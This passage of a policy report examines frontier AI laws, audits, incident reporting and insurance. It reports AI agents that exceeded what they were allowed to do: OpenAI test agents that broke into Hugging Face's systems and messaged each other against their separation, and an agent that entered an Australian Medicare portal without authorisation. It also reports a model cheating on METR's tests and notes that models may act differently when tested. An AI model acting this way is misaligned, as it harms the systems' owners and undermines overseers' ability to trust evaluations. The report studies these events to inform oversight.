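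Control over auditors could matter more than control over the tests. The National Board has similar control over boiler inspectors, but its members are public officials. Under the reported plan, a body that AI companies created would decide who may audit them. Unlike a broker, an auditor who lost this approval after a harsh report could not appeal to a public agency.

If the authority opens in 2027, its founders will already have chosen their own auditors, who may start work before anyone has set their qualifications. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that the companies in its voluntary AI accord, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

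## Laws and pledges that rely on AI standards and auditors

At the end of 2026, a frontier developer could ignore most AI standards unless a law or its own public pledge committed it to an outside check. The EU's AI Act uses private standards much as the EU's law on pressure tanks does. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers, and California will approve auditors. Companies have also made pledges at the White House and in Paris.

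| Measure | Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | What the check is based on | Who sees the result | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company, though the European Commission can appoint its own experts | The company's safety framework, which the Commission can reject as inadequate | The Commission, with some summaries for the public | Large fines or withdrawal of the model |
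| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | The act's requirements | The company, with a summary for the public | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California's SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | State law and the auditor's own methods | The law does not require publication | No set penalty, but a court can consider the audit |
| White House accord | The company | The company's own controls | A committee of the company's board | No set penalty |
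| Paris call | Undecided | A common framework that nobody has written yet | The public, unless the result is sensitive | No set penalty |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and controlling the safety of products such as lifts and pressure equipment. High-risk systems that follow a harmonised standard get the usual presumption that they comply.

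Makers of most high-risk systems in the first group assess their own compliance. Makers of systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits may do so only if they follow a harmonised standard or a common specification. If they don't, or if neither exists, an approved inspection body has to check the system.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The EU has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the standards were late. In November 2025 it proposed that the duties start only once it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the two new dates.

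The EU could have avoided a delay even though the standards were late, because a company can comply with the act without a harmonised standard and the Commission could have written common specifications. Some governments were also late to choose the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. The missing standards probably explain why the EU delayed these duties in particular. Lobbying and worries about competitiveness help explain why it gave companies more time instead of writing interim rules. The final law has fixed dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are unfinished.

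The delay did not affect the duties for frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet, so companies can follow a code of practice instead.

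Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. They finished in July 2025, after a little over nine months, whereas the European standards committee had missed its deadline after nearly two years. The experts did not have to win a vote among the participants, which saved time but also means that the code is not a consensus standard.

Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework, decides how much risk is acceptable and explains its decision to the Commission. The developer normally has to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or it has searched and found nobody suitable. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has not signed must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

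The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These formal powers are strong, but the Commission will have to decide when a company's framework is too weak, and neither the act nor the code sets a numerical limit on risk to guide that decision.

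### Audits in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. The House vote was 110 to 0 and the main Senate vote was 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report on a new model before they deploy it.

The audits start a year later. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

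The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance. The act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards mostly cover how to gather and weigh evidence, not how dangerous a model may be. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test its models' hacking abilities every six months, and does so while making small improvements to the models every month. The auditor could find that the developer had kept its promise, even though most versions went untested.

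Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of it. The state may also publish a list of developers that comply, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Customers could check this list before choosing a model.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, which a developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in about every half hour. The same company could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Illinois act. The act does not give injured people a new right to sue. A company could still lose customers over a bad audit, but only if the summary has enough detail to show that the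 audit was bad.

### Approved auditors in California

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's two laws of 9 September 2026 concern the auditors themselves. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

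The enacted text of SB 813, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for these organisations. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them or ending their designation, for reasons such as false statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but public officials make the final decision.

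Each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same model. An organisation may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It might still assess a company leniently to win next year's work. The organisations must report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding that affect their independence, but they need not report what they found at each company.

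SB 813 does not require any company to hire an auditor. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft offered a strong incentive to do so. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have had to presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. American courts already treat industry standards in much the same way. The change gives companies less reason to pay for an audit, but it also makes it harder for them to defend themselves in court with a lenient one.

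Illinois requires audits and California will approve auditors, so each has enacted about half of what the boiler states had. A developer could combine the two by hiring a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit. But the Illinois requirement starts on the day of California's deadline for writing its criteria, so the first audits may begin before California has designated anyone.

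California may go further. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws within two months, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own plan the same week. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one part of OpenAI's plan as "reverse federalism", in which federal law would adopt recent and pending state laws.

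### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company made four commitments, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

- to monitor its models during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems
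- to have an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- to have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Seven companies made earlier promises to President Biden in July 2023. O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the promises did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. A later version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), was meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. The 2026 accord likewise notes that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later.

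The accord is more specific about audits than the 2023 promises, but each company still picks its own auditor, who does not need a licence. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, sees this arrangement as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. The arrangement also lets a company avoid auditors with a reputation for strictness.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which leaves the company to decide what the controls are meant to do. If a company designs a monitoring system to catch half of its agents' unauthorised actions, the system is operating as intended when it catches half.

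The companies agreed on 3 December to hire auditors and set up internal teams by 31 December 2026, and to announce how they will put their controls in place, CNA reported. Their minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and they only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. An auditor who starts in December could therefore have no minimum standards to work from for a month, and the committee might hold its review before the auditor has finished any work.

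The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against companies that deceive the public, might punish a company for breaking its promise.

In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, including by falsely claiming to follow a voluntary advertising industry code. The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. When a company deceives the public for the first time, the FTC usually has to obtain an order and can seek fines only if the company then breaks it.

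The FTC would have a fairly easy case against a company that promised to hire an auditor and never did, but it would struggle to show that a company's controls were not "robust", because the accord does not define the word. The accord also does not make clear whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. The Cato Institute worries that this vagueness gives the government too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes. Vague promises can also help companies avoid punishment, so both sides have something to gain from clearer terms.

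The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. He is also vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a new government group that is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. The group has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, just after the companies' own deadlines.

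### The Paris call

President Macron of France brought together about 50 participants from governments, companies and research on 9 November 2026. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands backed it, along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to BetaKit. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary attended the meeting.

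The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the work of an existing international network. The developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to have ways of shutting the models down. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository in a standard format, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This would improve on the White House accord, which does not promise the public any results. With results in one format, outsiders could compare companies and notice if one kept leaving out the same test.

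The governments promised to set up confidential channels for reporting serious risks and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Either step could have helped engineers like those BART dismissed, but only if it led to legal protection.

The announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. The promise about independent experts also leaves companies some choice of experts. In September, Anthropic had declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, according to Fladgate. A company could do the same under the Paris call and still keep its promise if another qualified group tested the model.

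### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Under the 1882 act, British boiler owners had 24 hours to report an explosion. The main deadlines for frontier AI developers are generally longer, and they start when the developer learns of an incident.

| Rule | Normal deadline | Urgent deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cyberattack, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious harm | 2 days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
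| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | 15 days | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency office, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General |

A boiler explosion was obvious, so the British act needed only a simple definition. The American laws have to define a "critical safety incident" for software, and they do so narrowly. In California, most kinds of incident count only if they cause death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk results in harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Illinois's SB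 315 uses the same phrase. Two incidents in 2026 showed how much such a definition can leave out.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

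OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, alongside reports by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had been messaging each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

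Other companies could learn from these reports within about six weeks, and the reports were far more detailed than a short notice to a regulator. But OpenAI held the agents' records, so outside investigators, unlike a Board of Trade court, depended on the company's cooperation. The FTC can compel testimony in its investigation, though its purpose is to enforce the law rather than to explain technical failures to other developers.

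Since nobody appears to have been hurt, California's law might not have required a report. That would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU code fits this case better because it mentions cyberattacks.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting data on public health spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It obtained statistics that were not public at the time. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

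OpenAI discovered the breach in August but notified the Australian government only on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the notice went to a public email inbox. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, but the government received no formal notice then. OpenAI later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

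The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. Even if OpenAI discovered it on 1 August, 44 of those days had already passed. A 72-hour deadline would have forced OpenAI to report the breach by 3 September at the latest, but it would not have made the company notice it sooner. That would have required better records of what its agents were doing and someone to check them. The White House accord's promise to monitor for hacking is therefore at least as relevant as a reporting deadline.

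No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notification was up to them and that they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, and HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences.

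### Australia's proposed regulator

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. To operate in Australia, frontier companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new rules. Government standards would set out these duties, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties". Australia's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The plan would give the government a larger part in writing the rules than American states had with the boiler code.

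The proposal does not yet settle who would choose the evaluators or how much access they would get to a company's models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the definition of a frontier company and the content of the evaluations among the open questions.

The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI systems. This could persuade directors to spend more on controlling those systems. It could also give companies a reason to keep quiet about breaches that outsiders have not noticed. The review therefore recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and weaknesses. American airlines already share flight data under similar protections. For AI, the protections would have to cover honest reporting without excusing any negligence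 it reveals.

A regulator would also have to decide which incidents companies must report. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond acceptable limits, according to an Axios report that Fladgate summarises. If companies had to send a full report on each one within 72 hours, officials could easily miss the few that mattered most. The regulator could instead ask for immediate notice when an agent enters someone else's system, and for regular totals of less serious cases, which would help show whether an apparently minor problem was becoming more common. The Australian government plans to introduce its bill in 2027 but has yet to define an incident or set the reporting deadline.

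## Testing, auditing and insuring frontier AI

A boiler inspector could measure a plate's thickness and use a formula to calculate the highest safe pressure. Auditors of frontier AI have no such formula, but they can test a model's capabilities, try to get past its safeguards, or examine the company that built it.

A capability test might give a model 100 programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because better tools or a different prompt might have let it succeed. Testers also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, so that they can find the worst case.

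In a safeguard test, the tester leaves the protections on and tries to get past them. Suppose a filter fails once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 500 attempts has about a 61% chance of seeing no failure, while a criminal who makes 10,000 will almost certainly get through. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

An organisational audit covers matters such as who can approve a release, how the company protects its models from theft, and which models its own staff use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead people in several ways:

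- The company may have a riskier model that the auditor never saw, such as one for internal use.
- It may change the filters, tools or instructions around the model after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when an agent combines several tools.
- The public service may be secure even though thieves could reach the stored model.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

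METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, its early submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

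| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

None of these methods is clearly right. Counting cheating attempts as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

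The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement was reasonable, but it relied on the developer's own data. The boiler committee also used judgement when it chose a factor of safety of five, but it applied that factor to measurements that a second inspector could repeat.

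### GPT-6 Astra under two test set-ups

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports results from two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other used OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

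| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the "high" setting, the gap between the harnesses is even wider (45 percentage points). With OpenAI's features, the model did better with reasoning effort set to none than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

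OpenAI had already criticised the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Developers have an interest in test set-ups that suit their models, but OpenAI had a fair point, since customers use its models with these features switched on.

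ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them. It uses the standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the other to see how well a model does with features its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two kinds by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

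The same problem would affect a test of hacking ability, where a misleading score matters more than it does on a puzzle. A common set-up helps customers choose between models, but a safety tester should also try the set-up that gets the most out of each model, because an attacker will use whatever works.

### What a pass mark would need

A rule might require extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of 24 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure, but would need the safeguards under either of the other methods. Even the estimate that exempts it has a confidence interval that runs up to 40 hours, so the model would still need the safeguards if the rule required the whole interval to be below 24 hours.

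A workable pass mark would therefore need at least:

- a specific harm, and a level of ability at which that harm becomes too likely
- evidence that the test score predicts the harm in real use
- fixed rules for tools, memory, computing budget, number of attempts and cheating
- a margin for measurement error
- private test questions that the developer cannot use for training
- a check that the company releases the same model that the auditor tested, and a rule for when changes require a new test.

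Testers could settle most of these points by agreement, as the boiler committee did when it specified how steel makers should pull and bend their samples. Evidence that the score predicts the harm is much harder to get. The Franklin Institute could burst boilers in a quarry to check its theories, but nobody can let a model help with a real biological attack to check a test's prediction.

Companies' own promises do not fill this gap. Brundage and colleagues found that safety frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and that companies' claims about their safeguards were often too vague to verify.

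### The four assurance levels

An audit can range from a few weeks of testing to years of constant monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. A higher level means that the auditor has checked more and taken less on trust, not that the company is safer.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor still has to assume | Rough cost |
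|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents and a few interviews | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, decision records and staff from several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
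| 3: high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

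At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that managers followed the release rules. These checks would catch carelessness and selective reporting but probably not a secret model, a kind of concealment that boiler inspectors seldom had to consider.

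A level 3 auditor would aim to confirm that every large training run had been reported. Level 4 is meant to work even against a company or country determined to cheat. The paper suggests that level 4 might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 it estimated that level 2 would be possible by mid-2026, level 3 by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but it called the last two dates uncertain and dependent on large investments starting soon. The scheme is designed for models that a company keeps on its own computers, and only part of it applies to models that anyone can download.

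One obstacle to the top two levels is making sure the auditor has seen everything. Somebody could switch off a safety feature, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and leave little trace. Hidden training is also hard to rule out. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and cannot explain what 4% of them have been doing. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those 4,000 chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is enough to pass the EU's threshold for the most powerful models. The developer could therefore have trained such a model in secret, even with records that seemed to account for the other 96% of its chips.

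Frontier AI systems also change often, which can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically after an important change, but experts do not yet agree on which changes should count as important.

Deeper access also creates a security risk, because a thief could steal a model through any auditor able to copy it. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried out a system that lets auditors run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. They have used it only on small AI systems that were not in commercial use.

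### Auditors' independence and pay

OpenAI gave METR confidential information about GPT-5.6 Sol on the condition that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff approve METR's post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had accepted the same terms when it tested an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

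Even an unpaid evaluator can depend on a developer, because the developer could respond to a harsh report by denying it access to the next model. Payment adds to this pressure. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that fees not depend on the audit's result, and that people wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and a developer.

The paper also recommends that auditors avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and charged them equally would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, and the White House accord has only six corporate signatories. Auditors would have to find other work, or the limit would have to be higher, which the paper allows for.

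The more basic problem is that the company usually chooses and pays its auditor. Insurers, regulators or large customers could pay instead, or an industry-wide levy could fund the audits. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they do not recommend a single payment model because there is little evidence on which works best.

Some of the best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The experiment randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid those auditors from a central fund. They also knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and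 the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. It is still a good argument against letting AI companies pick their own auditors, which the Illinois law and the White House accord both allow.

Having insurers pay auditors may not be ideal either. An insurer wants an accurate picture of the risk before it sells a policy, but after an accident it may have to pay if the victims win in court. Trout and colleagues, who strongly favour a larger role for insurers, cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped protect clients from lawsuits by hiding damaging information. An auditor who answered to an insurer would therefore still need a duty to report serious dangers to someone else.

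### An "auditor of auditors"

Incompetent auditors can make a rule worthless even if they aren't corrupt. By some estimates, more than 500 British firms offer to check AI systems, but Trout and colleagues report that few if any are accredited by the national accreditation body.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board after Enron's collapse in 2001 exposed serious failures by the company's accountants. The AI version would write standards for auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or take away their accreditation. It could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether both reach the same conclusion. A government would have to approve its standards, and much of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

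This design has a clearer safeguard against capture than the AI companies' own planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but it would need a law and experts. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI at the end of 2025. Some of them would have to leave testing to oversee the rest.

Auditors may also need protection from lawsuits by the companies they criticise. An auditor is usually much smaller than an AI developer and might refuse the riskiest work for fear of being sued. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, but not for careless ones.

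Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, or for UL Solutions, a commercial descendant of Underwriters Laboratories. They know the practical difficulties well, but some of their employers could gain from a rule requiring audits.

### What AI insurance covers

Many businesses that use AI agents have insurance policies that do not mention AI. If an accountant's AI agent gives a client disastrous advice, the insurer might have to pay under an ordinary professional liability policy, even though it never charged for that risk. Insurers call this "silent coverage". Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026.

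Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary policies, partly because of a rise in lawsuits. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but these usually cap payouts in the tens of millions of dollars and may exclude a widespread failure at the company that supplies the model.

Trout and colleagues want to raise that maximum into the billions by 2030. Under their scheme, insurers would:

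- pool data on accidents and near misses
- model possible catastrophes
- support common safety standards
- write clearer contracts
- test customers' AI systems before selling a policy
- adjust the price for safeguards and usage
- monitor systems while the policy runs
- investigate claims and use the findings to improve the standards.

The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and his co-authors include staff from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The insurers and brokers would profit from a bigger market for AI insurance, and the AI companies would sell more easily to nervous customers. Not every author endorses every claim.

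These interests are a reason to be cautious about the paper's estimate that insurance could add $200 billion to US output over ten years. The underwriting company took the International Monetary Fund's forecast of AI's economic benefits and changed one input, a score for how well prepared the country is. It then attributed the whole difference between a good score and a poor one to insurers. It did not have the fund's full model, and much besides insurance affects how prepared a country is.

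The proposal to use test results in pricing is more promising, since a good test could reveal a new risk before anyone files a claim. But an insurer would face the same measurement problems as a regulator. If changing the harness can move a score from 55% to nearly 100%, two insurers could quote very different premiums for the same system.

The scheme also does less for frontier safety than its breadth suggests. It mainly serves businesses that build on or use frontier models, and for now it advises insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the models' developers. Insurers that do not cover these failures have little financial reason to inspect the developers. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for everyday uses of AI than for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

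### Why ordinary pricing fails

Insurers can usually predict their total costs because separate losses average out. Take 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the total is

$1 million × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)

or about $10 million, so a year that costs more than $130 million would be very rare. A premium of $12,000 per policy would bring in $120 million, enough to cover most years, and a modest reserve would cover nearly all the rest.

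Now suppose that every customer uses the same AI model, and that all the claims come from a fault in it. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a claim, and the average yearly cost is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need 83 years of premiums to cover that one payout.

Real customers are not all so closely linked, and many can switch to another supplier if a model fails. But according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost the United States an estimated tens of billions of dollars. A bad update to a widely used AI model could produce thousands of insurance claims at once.

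Rare disasters are also hard to price because there are few past cases to count. After ten years without one, an insurer could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance was below about 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. The technology would also have changed greatly by then. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy.

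Insurers can sometimes price a risk with little data. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report from the time estimated once every 20,000. A later study found the insurers' estimate roughly right. The insurers employed their own engineers and inspected the plants. But a reactor design can stay in use for decades, which gives inspectors much longer to learn its weaknesses than they would have with a frontier AI model.

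AI losses may be becoming less frequent relative to use, but larger. The underwriting company estimates that from 2023 to 2025 reported incidents doubled each year while usage grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%, though it admits that the data are poor. Over roughly the same period, typical court cases went from a chatbot inventing an airline refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer could see fewer claims per customer and still lose money because of one very large claim.

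If a single claim can exceed all of an insurer's premiums and reserves, selling more policies may only increase its risk of bankruptcy. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none above that. For larger losses they suggest a fund shared by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government guarantees. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and construction projects and airlines stalled until governments stepped in. If a government promised in advance to pay for an AI catastrophe, taxpayers would take on the largest losses, and the government would have a financial reason to inspect the developers itself.

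## Arguments for and against applying the model to frontier AI

Some of the best-known proposals would leave most inspection of AI developers to private bodies rather than to government, as boiler law did. Supporters think private bodies would hire experts and update their rules faster than an agency could. Critics ask who would control these bodies and whether companies would pick the most lenient one.

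### Licensed private regulators

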